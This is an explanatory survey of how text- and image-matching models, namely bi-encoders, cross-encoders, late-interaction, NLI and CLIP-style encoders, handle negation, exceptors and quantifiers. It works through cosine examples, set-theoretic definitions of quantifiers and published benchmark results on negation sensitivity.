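# Negation and quantifiers in retrieval, matching and inference models

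## Matching models and the logic of "not" and "all"

A text-matching system takes two pieces of text and returns a score for how well they agree. Search engines use these scores to rank documents, and chatbots that look things up before answering also depend on them. In most current systems, the score comes from a neural network that has learned which texts belong together from very large collections of example pairs. These networks are good at matching topics but much less reliable with the words that carry the logic of a sentence, such as "not", "except", "all" and "most". Changing one of these words can reverse what the sentence asserts but barely change the score.

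*NevIR* (Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme, 2023), a benchmark for negation in search, includes two paragraphs about nickel. In both, stainless steel replaces nickel as a cheap coinage metal late in the twentieth century. In the first, this happens everywhere "except in the United States and Canada", while in the second it happens "throughout" those two countries and elsewhere in the Americas. The paragraphs are otherwise identical, but only the first answers a search for countries that kept nickel coins after the switch to stainless steel.

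Before anyone searches, the system passes both paragraphs through an encoder, a network that turns a text into a list of numbers (its embedding) so that related texts have embeddings close together. When a query arrives, the system embeds it too and looks up the nearest stored embeddings. Suppose this first search returns 100 candidates, and a slower, more accurate model, the reranker, reorders them and keeps the best ten. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model then writes an answer from those ten. Both nickel paragraphs will very likely be among the first 100, and they should be, since both are about nickel coins. The answer then depends on their order. If the reranker ranks the second one higher, the user reads that the United States gave up nickel coins, with a source attached.

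"Nearest" usually means highest cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists, and ‖u‖ is the length of u, the square root of u · u. The cosine is 1 when u and v point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, none with a readable meaning of its own, but this example uses three. The first nickel paragraph is at (4, 3, 1) and the second is at (4, 3, −1), where the third number represents whether nickel coins survived. The products add up to 16 + 9 − 1 = 24 and each list has length √26, so the cosine is 24/26, or about 0.92. A page on tulip bulbs at (1, −3, 4) has a cosine of about −0.04 with the first paragraph.

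If the query's embedding is (3, 4, 1), it scores 0.96 with the first paragraph and 0.88 with the second, so the ranking is right. If it is (3, 4, 0), the two paragraphs tie at 0.94. A search can therefore tell two very similar documents apart, provided that the query's embedding also reflects the point on which they differ. If it doesn't, their order is a matter of luck.

### What each kind of model takes in

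The model in this example is a bi-encoder, which embeds the query and the document separately, as one vector each, and compares the vectors. It computes the paragraph's embedding without access to the query, and *MICE* (2026) points out that such a model cannot explicitly capture how query and document interact. In return, bi-encoders can search millions of documents with very little compute, because the documents are embedded in advance and, as *NeoMME* (2026) notes, standard nearest-neighbour indexes handle one-vector scores directly.

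A late-interaction model keeps one vector per token (a word or a piece of one). For each query token it finds the most similar document token, and it adds up these best matches. With query vectors u₁ … uₘ and document vectors u′₁ … u′ₙ, all of length 1, the score is

MaxSim = Σᵢ maxⱼ (uᵢ · u′ⱼ)

A late-interaction system can still encode documents in advance, but it has many more vectors to store and needs a specialised index to search them. Abdallah, Ali and Jatowt (2026), in *UIBK-Embedding*, trained a bi-encoder and a late-interaction model from the same starting network on the same data. The bi-encoder did better when a long query had to match as a whole, and the late-interaction model did better when a single name or phrase determined the match. This second advantage need not extend to a word like "except" in a document, because the score is a sum over the query's tokens, and a document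 word that is not the best match for any of them adds nothing directly. Such a word can affect the score only by changing the vectors of the words around it, since the encoder computes each token's vector in context.

A cross-encoder reads the query and document together as one sequence and outputs a single relevance score. Every token in the query can interact with every token in the document at every layer, so the model can relate "kept" in the query to "except" in the document. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) lists negation among the things that this design can capture and a single vector often loses. A particular cross-encoder may still not have learned to capture it.

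Cross-encoders are slow to run over a large collection. Their output for a document depends on the query, so it can't be computed in advance, and *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026) adds that the computation grows with the square of the text length. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), which counts reranking among the jobs for small, fast models, puts such models at 10 to 70 milliseconds per decision. At 10 milliseconds per pair, processed one after another, a million documents would take nearly three hours for one query, and a hundred would take a second. A faster model therefore selects candidates first, and the cross-encoder reranks only those. The cross-encoder is the model best suited to handling "except", but it can't recover a document that the first search missed.

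Natural language inference (NLI) models take a premise and a hypothesis and choose one of three labels: the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or leaves it open ("neutral"). For the hypothesis "The United States switched its coins to stainless steel", the right label is contradiction if the premise is the first nickel paragraph and entailment if it is the second. Many NLI models are cross-encoders that differ from rerankers in their training. Rerankers commonly learn from MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries and passages that Weller and colleagues describe as containing little negation, whereas NLI training data typically does contain it.

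### Cues, scope and kinds of opposition

A negation has a cue, the word or affix that negates, and a scope, the part of the sentence it applies to. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a woman who did not go to the movies but went to the theater instead. The cue is "not", and its scope stops before "but". A program that detected the cue and applied it to the whole sentence would wrongly negate the trip to the theater.

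Scope matters most when a negation is combined with a word like "all". "Not all passed" can be true when 29 students in a class of 30 passed. "All did not pass" can mean either that nobody passed or that not all passed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015) gives "All the boys didn't leave" as an example of this ambiguity, and the proverb "All that glitters is not gold" has the second meaning. The "not" can also appear in a different clause from the one it negates. Someone who says "I do not think it will rain" usually means that it will stay dry, although the "not" grammatically belongs with "think".

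Many cues don't look like negation words. Affixal negation is part of a word, as in "unlocked" or "harmless". Implicit negation is part of a word's meaning. For example, a door that "failed to open" stayed shut, and "refuse", "deny" and "lack" work similarly. Petcu and colleagues, who used their scheme to build two test sets for retrieval, distinguish both types from exceptors such as "besides" and "except". If S is the set of films with Tom Hanks and E contains only *Forrest Gump*, then "films with Tom Hanks besides *Forrest Gump*" means S \ E, everything in S that is not in E. Every correct answer to this query is also a correct answer to "films with Tom Hanks", whereas nothing can satisfy both a statement and its denial.

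Opposites also differ in strength. Two statements are contradictory when exactly one of them must be true, as with "All the samples were clean" and "Some sample was not clean". They are contrary when they cannot both be true but can both be false, as with "All the samples were clean" and "No sample was clean". An NLI model should label either pair a contradiction, so the label does not distinguish them. The difference matters when someone reasons from the label, because refuting "All the samples were clean" proves that some sample was not clean, but not that none was.

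Negative affixes often produce contraries. A person can be neither happy nor unhappy, although a door must be either locked or unlocked. So two negation cues don't reliably cancel, since someone who is "not unhappy" need not be happy. Checking whether a sentence has an odd or even number of negations will therefore give wrong answers, even where the scope is clear.

### Quantifiers as relations between sets

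Logicians treat "all", "some" and "most" as generalized quantifiers, which are relations between two sets. Let A be the students in a class and B the people who passed. Then A ∩ B is the set of students who passed, A \ B is the set who did not, and ∅ is the empty set. The definitions below follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generalized Quantifiers* (2005), and the last column applies them to a class of 30 in which 16 passed.

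| Quantifier | True when | 16 of 30 passed |
|---|---|---|
| some | A ∩ B ≠ ∅ | true |
| all | A ⊆ B (every member of A is in B) | false |
| no | A ∩ B = ∅ | false |
| not all | A ⊈ B | true |
| most | A ∩ B has more members than A \ B | true (16 against 14) |
| more than k | A ∩ B has more than k members | true for k = 15, false for k = 16 |

Cui, Hershcovich and Søgaard (2022), in *Generalized Quantifiers as a Source of Error in Multilingual NLU Benchmarks*, sort the sentences of inference tests by definitions of this kind. These definitions don't always match ordinary English. They treat "few" as the mirror image of "most", so 14 out of 30 would be "few", which not every speaker would accept. By the definition in the table, "All students passed" is true of a class with no students, so it does not entail "Some student passed". Aristotle, however, took "all" to imply that there is at least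 one. Anyone who writes an inference test that includes this step has to choose between the two readings, and a model whose answer fits the other reading is not obviously wrong.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also stresses that these words mean the same thing whatever the subject. "All" has the same meaning in a sentence about cats as in one about electrons. This partly explains why such words are difficult for systems that learn from topical matches. Replacing "all" with "no" in "all A are B" keeps the same A and B and changes only the relation between them.

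Replacing "all" with "no" also changes which inferences are valid. Monotonicity describes whether a statement stays true when one of its sets grows or shrinks. "All students passed with distinction" entails "All students passed", so with "all" the second set can grow. "All students passed" entails "All first-year students passed", so the first set can only shrink. With "no", both sets can only shrink. "No students passed" entails "No students passed with distinction", but the reverse does not hold, because some students may have passed without distinction.

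"Most" behaves like "all" in the second place, but in the first place it supports no inference from adding or removing a detail. If most students passed, most first-years may still have failed. The effect of adding a detail such as "with distinction" or "first-year" therefore depends on the quantifier and on where the detail goes. A model has to take account of the quantifier, which is often a single short word, rather than assume that the more detailed sentence always implies the less detailed one.

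### Topic, claim and answer

Two texts can match in at least three ways. They can share a topic, they can make the same claim, or one can answer the other. A single similarity score does not distinguish between these.

Philosophers have worked on the difference between the first two. Hawke (2017), in *Theories of Aboutness*, starts from what counts as staying on topic in a conversation. If the topic is Jane's profession, "Jane is a lawyer" is on topic, and "Jane is not a lawyer" seems equally so. Hawke concludes that negation "apparently preserves subject matter". *Truth, topicality, and transparency* (Hawke, Hornischer and Berto, 2024) models what a sentence expresses as its truth conditions paired with its subject matter. Some theories instead derive subject matter from truth conditions. Even if they are right, the two sentences about Jane show that subject matter doesn't determine truth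 conditions, which is the question that matters for matching models.

Answering a query is a third relation. "Jane is a lawyer" and "Jane is not a lawyer" both answer "Is Jane a lawyer?", so a good search engine should be able to return either. Weller and colleagues kept yes/no questions out of their benchmark because both documents in a pair would have been relevant. Only the negated sentence helps answer "Who on the board is not a lawyer?" A question makes no claim, so a document cannot strictly contradict it. Petcu and colleagues give, as an example of contradiction, a request for all movies with Tom Hanks paired with a document listing some movies without him. That list is useless to the person who asked, but it does not contradict the request.

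A sentence and its negation share a topic, so an embedding meant to capture topic should give them a high cosine. Someone collecting everything written on whether a drug damages the liver wants both the studies that found damage and those that found none. A fact-checker examining a false claim needs the documents that deny it. The high cosine is a fault only when the task depends on what the sentences claim, as in choosing between the nickel paragraphs or deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases.

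Missing a negation can be dangerous. Weller and colleagues reproduce a Google Search result on what to do about a seizure, which told users to hold the person down and put something in the person's mouth. The bullet points came from a University of Utah Health page that listed them as things not to do. The page was on topic and answered the query, but the search result left out the "do not".

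## What a single vector can and cannot separate

A sentence and its negation can end up with nearly the same embedding. The encoder may have learned too little about "not", which better training should help fix, or it may be impossible to represent negation with one vector per text compared by cosine, however the encoder is trained. The argument that it is impossible comes mainly from research on matching images with captions, and it supports a weaker conclusion than the one drawn from it.

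### The superposition argument

CLIP, a model from OpenAI for matching images with text, is a bi-encoder that embeds images with one network and captions with another, in the same space. All its embeddings have length 1, so the cosine is simply the dot product. Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, asked whether any space of this kind, however good the encoders, could meet four conditions:

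- Content: an image of a chair scores higher with "chair" than with "penguin". An image of both scores higher with either word than with "lamp". Two images of chairs that differ in colour or position are closer to each other than to an image of something else.
- Attributes: a red car beside a black ball has a different embedding from a black car beside a red ball.
- Space: images of the same objects in different arrangements have different embeddings, and images that share an arrangement are closer than images that don't.
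- Negation: "not chair" is further from "chair" than from any other text, and an image of a chair scores lower with "not chair" than with any other text. "Not chair" and "not penguin" are closer than "chair" and "penguin", because many images fit both negations.

Kang and colleagues conclude that a space meeting the content condition can't meet any of the others. Their first step is to work out where an image of two objects should go. They look for the unit vector with the highest total cosine to the two objects, minus its cosines to all other objects. If the objects' vectors are spread evenly, they add up to roughly zero, and the best choice is the sum of the two, scaled back to length 1:

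i(x, y) = (i(x) + i(y)) / ‖i(x) + i(y)‖

In a superposition, the embedding i(x) of an image of x is the sum of vectors for what the image contains. A sum is the same in any order, so it doesn't record which attribute belongs to which object. If i(red car) is the car vector plus a small "red" vector, then a red car with a black ball is car + red + ball + black, and so is a black car with a red ball. In text, the same problem arises with "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog".

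The caption "not chair" should score high with every image except one of a chair. If the image vectors are evenly spread, the best position for this caption is −i(x), the exact opposite of the chair image's vector. Reversing two vectors leaves the angle between them unchanged, so "not chair" and "not penguin" are exactly as far apart as "chair" and "penguin", and the negation condition fails.

### What the proof covers

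The four conditions are inequalities, so a whole region of vectors can satisfy each one. The proof replaces each region with a single point, the optimum of an objective that Kang and colleagues chose. A small example shows that this step matters.

The vectors for "chair", "penguin" and "lamp" can lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, with each image at the same point as its caption. This is the even spread that the proof assumes, and any two concepts have a cosine of −0.5. With a third dimension for negation, "not chair" can be −0.6 times the chair vector plus 0.8 in the third dimension, rather than a complete reversal of the chair vector. The other negations can be built in the same way. Each still has length 1, since 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.

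| Pair | Cosine with exact opposites | Cosine with a negation dimension |
|---|---|---|
| "chair", "not chair" | −1 | −0.6 |
| "penguin", "not chair" | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| "chair", "penguin" | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| "not chair", "not penguin" | −0.5 | 0.46 |

The two negations are now closer than the two objects, as the condition requires. The other negation requirements also hold for these three concepts. The content condition holds too, as long as differently coloured chairs stay close to the chair's point. This arrangement doesn't need an unusually large space, because Kang and colleagues assume no more concepts than dimensions, and evenly spread concepts leave one dimension free.

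The attribute argument has a similar gap. Kang and colleagues define the encoders so that different images get different embeddings. Two different unit vectors always have a cosine below 1, which is all the condition requires for the swapped colours. Kang and colleagues do check that adding random noise to the sums leaves the swapped pairs almost identical, but this doesn't rule out a network learning a component that separates them.

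The proof covers only encoders that place everything at those optima, not every encoder that meets the conditions. The example shows only that a suitable space exists for three concepts, and a network trained on real captions may never learn one like it. Still, *SpaceVLM* (2025) constructs useful vectors for negated captions in CLIP's own space. It uses a language model to split a caption into what the image should contain and what it should not. It then computes one unit vector at the centre of the region near the first and away from the second, and scores images with the usual dot product. Kang and colleagues had concluded that any fix must stop representing images and texts as unit vectors.

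Single vectors do have proven limits of another kind. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) shows that the dimension of the embeddings limits how many different sets of top results a system can return, whatever the query. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) constructs a family of search problems, indexed by a number m, in which single vectors need a dimension that grows exponentially with m. Using several vectors per text, scored with a form of late interaction, requires a total size that grows only as a power of m. These theorems concern the number of combinations that queries have to pick out, whereas separating one sentence from its negation takes a single dimension.

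### From captions to sentences

Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, carry the argument over to text. They make three assumptions, which ordinary bi-encoders satisfy: each sentence has one unit vector, decisions depend only on cosine, and the scorer can't compare individual tokens. Writing e(q) for the embedding of a query q, the system accepts a candidate c as having the same meaning when the cosine reaches a threshold τ:

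cos(e(q), e(c)) ≥ τ

For this to work reliably, a paraphrase q⁺ should beat a near-miss q⁻, a slightly edited sentence with a different meaning, by some margin γ:

cos(e(q), e(q⁺)) ≥ cos(e(q), e(q⁻)) + γ

Their theorem, which they label informal, concerns encoders that keep a composed text close to its parts. They argue that any such encoder must have some near-misses that no fixed margin separates from paraphrases. These near-misses may differ from the original in which word a modifier belongs to, who did what to whom, or negation and its scope. As a corollary, every threshold accepts some near-miss or rejects some paraphrase.

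Ralev and colleagues leave out the full formalisation for text and refer to Kang and colleagues for the proofs, so the gap described above also applies to text. The negation condition for captions creates a further difficulty, because it puts a text further from its negation than from anything else. A search engine that followed this rule would rank pages on unrelated topics above a relevant study with a negative finding. The margin condition is much weaker, so it is harder to prove unattainable.

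A simple encoder can meet this requirement for plain negation. Suppose the topic takes up 90% of a vector's squared length, and one signed number, which records whether the sentence affirms or denies, takes up the other 10%. Paraphrases then have a cosine of 1, a sentence and its denial have 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and sentences on unrelated topics have at most 0.1. Topics stay together, and the margin between a paraphrase and a denial is 0.2. Scope and word order would need further components, which would have to share the same fixed length. This competition for space is the part of the theorem that survives, and Ralev and colleagues call it a tension between retrieval and composition. Evidence on its severity is mixed. Their own retraining reduced general retrieval accuracy, while *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) reports better handling of negation with comparable general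 performance.

Superposition explains confusion about what "not" applies to better than it explains insensitivity to "not" itself. If a sentence's embedding were the sum of its word vectors, "The first drug worked, not the second" and "The second drug worked, not the first" would have identical embeddings. But "The drug did not work" would still differ from "The drug worked", because "not" would add its own vector. Real encoders aren't pure sums, since they compute each token's vector in context. If a model barely responds to a plain "not", the likelier reason is that the word contributes little to the embedding.

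### A negation component that is too small

How small is too small depends on what else changes between two texts. Suppose a sentence's embedding is a topic vector of length 1. Negating the sentence adds a component of 0.2 at right angles to the topic. Rewording it without changing the meaning adds a component of 0.4 in a third direction, because the new words have slightly different associations. A component of size s at right angles gives a cosine of 1/√(1 + s²) with the original:

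- the negated sentence: 1/√1.04 ≈ 0.98
- the paraphrase: 1/√1.16 ≈ 0.93

The embedding encodes the negation, but the negated sentence still ranks above the paraphrase. No threshold can therefore accept the paraphrase and reject the negated sentence. A threshold of 0.9 accepts both, 0.95 accepts only the negated sentence, and 0.99 rejects both. For the paraphrase to score 0.05 higher than the negated sentence, the negation component would have to grow from 0.2 to about 0.54.

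Real encoders can rate a negated sentence as more similar to the original than a sentence with a smaller change in meaning. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a long sentence about grants has a cosine of 0.96 with a version that adds "very well" and 0.98 with a version that adds a negation.

### Why training keeps it small

Most embedding models learn from a contrastive loss. A training batch contains n queries q₁ … qₙ, each with its matching document d₁ … dₙ, and the other queries' documents serve as wrong answers:

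L = −(1/n) Σᵢ log [ exp(cos(qᵢ, dᵢ)/T) / Σⱼ exp(cos(qᵢ, dⱼ)/T) ]

The fraction is the matching document's share of the total over all documents in the batch, and the loss is low when that share is close to 1. The temperature T controls how sensitive the loss is to differences in cosine. Training pushes each wrong document away in proportion to its share of the total.

Ralev and colleagues used a batch of 64 and a temperature of 0.1. With these settings, if the right document scores 0.9 and the other 63, all on different topics, score 0.1, the loss for that query is about 0.02. Further training can reduce it by almost nothing, even if the model ignores every "not" in the batch. If a negated copy of the right document that scores 0.88 replaces one of the 63, the loss rises to about 0.61, nearly all of it due to that copy. Training strongly favors a larger negation component only when the batch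 contains such copies. Without them, enlarging that component mostly takes length away from the topic component, on which the loss does depend.

Pairs of captions that differ only by a negation are rare in ordinary data. *Know-Thy-Not* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites a count in which only 0.7% of the captions in LAION-400M, a large image-caption collection, contain a negation word. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues, 2026) notes that even very large batches rarely pair "a dog on the grass" with "a dog not on the grass". A model can therefore reach a low loss by tracking only which things a caption mentions.

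Kim and colleagues argue that the failure on negation is inherent in single embeddings. For the caption "a cat without a dog", their simplified model defines β as the dot product of the caption's embedding with a "dog" direction. An image of a cat alone then outscores an otherwise identical image with a dog exactly when β is negative. The images that match the caption contain no dogs, so pulling the caption towards them does not push β below zero. With the caption embedding's length fixed at 1, the match is closest when β is zero, and the two images then tie.

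This explanation of why matching pairs alone don't teach exclusion covers only half of the loss. The other half pushes the caption away from the other images in the batch, and any of those that contain a dog push β below zero. Kim and colleagues reply that deliberately chosen wrong answers teach only a general "without" component, which is the same whatever the caption excludes. Their derivation treats a caption's embedding as a sum of token vectors. They also assume that an image can contain a dog or lack one but can never contain the opposite of a dog. Text differs because a document can deny something outright, so a text encoder has negated documents to match with negated queries.

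### Negation that the score does not use

If training leaves a negation component that is too small, researchers should be able to find it in existing models. Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Logic*, looked for it in CLIP, using photographs with labelled objects. For each type of object X, they subtracted the embedding of "X" from that of "not X". The difference was 31% as long as an embedding, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.95 between the embeddings of the two captions. The differences pointed in similar directions across object types, with an average cosine of 0.62.

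They then ranked the photographs by this difference alone. A photograph without the object ranked above one with it 70% of the time (an AUC of 0.70, where guessing gives 0.50). With the full score, the rankings for "a X" and "no X" were almost the same (a rank correlation of 0.94), and under "no X" a photograph without the object ranked above one with it only about 11% of the time. For five versions of CLIP that other groups had fine-tuned, mostly to handle negation, the figure was between 9% and 19%. Alshehri and colleagues conclude that CLIP encodes negation but that the dot product doesn't reflect it, because the part of the embedding that represents X is much larger and dominates the sum.

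Each caption's embedding can be split into the part along the plain object vector and the remainder. Multiplying the remainder by larger and larger factors raised the success rate for negation from 12% to about 66%. Swapping remainders between objects lowered the success rate of the remainders alone from 65% to 51%, so the useful part is specific to the object and not just a general sign that the caption contains a negation.

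Two of their results limit this conclusion. The remainder was informative for "not a X" (65%) but barely informative for "no X" (53%), which was the wording used in the ranking comparison. For "no", much of the information may therefore be missing from the embedding, not just outweighed. For "neither A nor B", the remainder pointed towards photographs that contained the objects, so amplifying it could not help.

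Sammani and colleagues found a clearer signal of negation inside CLIP's text encoder, before the final embedding. They had a language model negate 4,000 captions and trained a linear classifier to tell originals from negations. It was right at least 99% of the time at the fourth layer of three CLIP models. This is limited evidence, since a classifier can succeed by detecting words like "no" without any information about what they apply to. Their search test gives stronger evidence. When they shifted the encoder's internal states along the direction separating originals from negations, without retraining CLIP, the share of correct top results on 900 simple negated queries rose from 45% to 54%, as judged by a vision-language model.

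Models that match sound clips with captions behave similarly. Kuan and Lee (2026), in *The Sound of Absence*, made 1,000 pairs of clips that differed only in the presence of one sound, and tested five versions of CLAP, the audio counterpart of CLIP. Changing "with" to "with no" moved a caption's embedding only 30% as far as replacing one of the sounds it mentioned. The two captions were slightly closer to each other than paraphrases were, as in the toy calculation. When the caption asked for the sound, the clip containing it scored 0.072 higher on average than the clip without it. When the caption excluded the sound, the clip containing it still scored 0.018 higher, so negation reduced the preference for that clip by three quarters but did not reverse it.

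Kuan and Lee describe this as negation being under-encoded, whereas Alshehri and colleagues place the fault in the scoring. The measurements fit either description, because a component can be too small only relative to the others in the same sum. In practice, the choice is between retraining the encoder to enlarge the component and changing how the score weights it. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, changed the weighting in text-only models, giving more weight to the dimensions that best separated negations from paraphrases. The models handled negation better with their parameters unchanged, so at least some of the information was already in the text embeddings. Cao applies these weights only to tasks that depend on negation and keeps the original embeddings for the rest, where topic matters more.

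## Similarity scores after one word is changed

The simplest way to check whether a sentence embedding responds weakly to negation is to insert a "not" and measure how far the embedding moves. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* does this with the grant sentence, which has 44 words and states that additional funding "may be" available. With the multilingual encoder SONAR, the sentence scored 0.98 with its negation ("may not be") and 0.96 with a harmless rewording ("may very well be").

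The example has several problems. The rewording adds two words, while the negation adds only one. "Very well" also changes the meaning slightly by making the funding sound more likely. The original and negated sentences don't contradict each other, because someone who doesn't know whether there will be money can truthfully say both that it may be available and that it may not. Even without these problems, one example couldn't show how often the pattern occurs.

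### Edits and controls

A fairer test uses many sentences and edits each one in two ways. One edit changes the meaning, and the other, a control, changes the wording by the same amount but keeps the meaning. The experimenter then computes the cosine between each edited sentence and its original. If the encoder responds to meaning, the meaning-changing edits should mostly have lower cosines than the controls. Without controls, a cosine of 0.98 for negated sentences might mean only that changing any one word in a 44-word sentence has little effect on the cosine.

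The result can depend on how much of the wording the control changes. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) measured word overlap as the number of distinct words that two texts share, divided by the number that occur in either (the Jaccard similarity). Replacing "withhold" with "administer" reverses an eleven-word instruction to withhold a study drug, but the two versions share 10 of 12 distinct words, an overlap of 0.83. On average, reversed instructions had an overlap of about 0.72 with the originals, while faithful rewrites in different words had an overlap of 0.06.

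With these unequal edits, the reversal moved the embedding less than the rewrite in all 180 comparisons, which covered 20 instructions and nine encoder configurations. When Frias held the word overlap constant, the reversal moved the embedding more than the rewrite in 29 of 36 comparisons. That second figure is rough, because each condition had only ten pairs and a single language model generated them all. Even so, much of the first result must come from the number of words each edit changed.

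The unequal comparison still shows how a similarity threshold will behave in practice, because real paraphrases often share few words with the original, while denials can share nearly all of them. Testing whether an encoder responds to meaning at all requires edits of similar size. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (2025) compared one-word replacements and found that antonyms produced larger angles than synonyms in every model tested. This is the right direction, though the angles were smaller than expected.

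Kuan and Lee compared negating a sound in a caption with replacing it. Negation moved the embedding only 12% as far as replacement did in WAVE-7B, an audio-language model, and 30% as far in CLAP. In the CLIP experiments by Alshehri and colleagues, "without a" and "lacking a" carried less usable information about negation than "not a", so a result for one negation cue may not hold for the others.

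### Inserting "not" or an article

Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026), in *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, turned this design into a procedure that needs no human labels, which they call Concept Separation Curves. For each sentence they make up to three versions with an added "not" and up to three controls with an added "a" or "the", or the Dutch equivalents. Each version has exactly one extra word, at a random position. They then smooth the cosines for each kind of edit into a curve, scale both curves to the same total, and measure how much the curves overlap:

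overlap = Σₛ min(control(s), negated(s))

Here s ranges over the possible cosines, and the two functions give the share of each kind of edit at that cosine. Suppose 80% of the controls score between 0.95 and 1, and the other 20% between 0.90 and 0.95. Of the negated sentences, 10% score between 0.95 and 1, 30% between 0.90 and 0.95, and 60% below 0.90. The overlap is 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30. An overlap of 0 means the two curves are completely separate, and 1 means they are identical.

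The measure doesn't show which curve is on which side. If the controls and negated sentences in the example changed places, the overlap would still be 0.30, even though the encoder would now place negated sentences closer to the originals than harmlessly edited ones. Keuren and colleagues acknowledge this, and readers have to inspect the curves along with the number.

Keuren and colleagues got their best result with GroNLP, a Dutch version of the language model BERT, on 4,738 short Dutch descriptions of job skills. The controls stayed close to the originals, the negated versions were further away, and the overlap was only 0.022. On the same descriptions, FastText, an older embedding method, had an overlap of 0.665, and its negated sentences were closer to the originals than the controls were. The table gives some of their overlaps.

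| Model | Dutch job skills | Short English web texts | English survey questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GroNLP (Dutch) | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| LaBSE (multilingual) | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| TF-IDF (weighted word counts) | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| FastText (Dutch) | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| MPNet (English) | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

GroNLP does badly on English, as expected if the test measures knowledge of a language. But TF-IDF, which counts words and gives rarer ones more weight without representing their meaning, separates the two edits better than FastText or MPNet on the job skills. This is probably because "niet" ("not") is rarer in job descriptions than "de" or "het" ("the"), so adding it changes the weighted counts more. A low overlap can therefore come from word frequency alone. A stricter control would insert a word that is about as rare as the negation but doesn't change the meaning.

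A bigger problem is that the procedure can put a word in front of any other word, which can make the text ungrammatical. For example, "making decisions" can become "making not decisions". In a longer sentence, most positions for "not" produce text that isn't the negation of the original and may be meaningless. The cosine then partly measures how the encoder reacts to ungrammatical text. The controls have the same problem, and some also change the meaning slightly, since "a bike" and "the bike" are not always interchangeable. Keuren and colleagues describe a check with more grammatical English negations but report no separate result for it.

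Text length also affects the scores. On Dutch web texts, GroNLP's overlap was 0.09 when the texts were as short as the job skills and 0.29 for texts of all lengths. One added word is a smaller part of a longer text, so scores from collections with different sentence lengths are hard to compare.

MPNet's near-total overlap is questionable. Its curves had a second peak near a cosine of −1, which would mean that adding one word, even an article, can nearly reverse an embedding's direction. Keuren and colleagues suggest that the model reacts strongly to changes in word position. An error in the set-up is also possible, because a widely used sentence encoder built on MPNet did well in a test with more natural sentences.

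### Editing the meaning and regenerating the sentence

*Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) creates test pairs by editing the meaning of a sentence and leaving the grammar to a text generator. A parser first converts the sentence into an Abstract Meaning Representation, a graph of who does what to whom. A rule then changes one part of the graph, for example by negating a verb or by swapping the dog and the man in "the dog bit the man". The text generator turns the edited graph back into a sentence. Finally, an NLI model compares the new sentence with the original, and the pair is kept only if the model classifies the two as contradictory with more than 90% confidence.

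Two annotators checked 200 of the surviving pairs and judged that the meaning had changed in 98% to 100% of them. They rated the new sentence less fluent in 34% to 45% of the pairs. This is a large improvement on random insertion, but the awkward sentences may still get lower similarity scores for reasons unrelated to meaning, which would make the test easier.

An encoder makes an error if it places the edited sentence at least as close to the original as a paraphrase of the original. The table illustrates the five edits with an invented sentence, "The small dog chased the cat", and gives the error rates that Li and colleagues found across 29 embedding models.

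| Edit | Example | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym | The large dog chased the cat | 30.96% |
| Negation | The small dog did not chase the cat | 29.17% |
| Exchanged roles | The cat chased the small dog | 20.84% |
| Removed detail | The dog chased the cat | 10.33% |
| Hypernym (a more general word) | The small animal chased the cat | 8.69% |

The typical encoder ranks a negated sentence below a real paraphrase about 70% of the time, so it often detects negation but is far from reliable.

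The low rates at the bottom of the table may be partly due to the filter, which keeps only contradictions. "The small dog chased the cat" entails both "The dog chased the cat" and "The small animal chased the cat", so the filter should discard both edits. The edits that survive are less typical, such as removing a detail that happened to be a "not". The 8.69% therefore doesn't show that encoders cope well with ordinary generalisation. Li and colleagues explain the hypernym result by saying that a more general word changes the meaning only subtly, but a subtle change should leave the edited sentence closer to the original and produce more errors.

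The wording of the paraphrase again makes a large difference. Li and colleagues took paraphrases from PAWS, where they reuse most of the original's words (an average word overlap of 0.9), and from a collection written by ChatGPT, where they reuse far fewer (0.4). LaBSE had the best combined score of all 29 models on PAWS, at 0.97, but scored only 0.54 on the ChatGPT paraphrases, where sentence-t5-large did best with 0.80. The MPNet-based encoder, all-mpnet-base-v2, came eighth overall, and Li and colleagues single it out as robust across all five edits.

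Cao found a similar error rate for negation using pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity. A program added a grammatical negation to the first sentence of each pair. For pairs rated nearly equivalent (0.8 to 1 on a scale from 0 to 1), the negated sentence was closer to the first sentence than the paraphrase was in about 23% of cases, averaged over the models. For pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8, it was closer in 52%. Cao concludes that embeddings treat a negated sentence roughly as people treat a sentence that says much the same thing but differs in some important information.

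Other edits sometimes have a smaller effect than negation. Ralev and colleagues found that, after ordinary retrieval training, reversing a spatial relation left the embedding almost unchanged, while negation moved it somewhat more. In the template sentences of *Perceptual Reality Transformer* (2025), the small encoder MiniLM always ranked the faithful description above its negation, but it failed every time when a minimal edit changed the duration, motion or location instead. CLIP's text encoder did poorly on several minimal edits, but it was correct in 90% of the negation trials when the wrong option used different wording.

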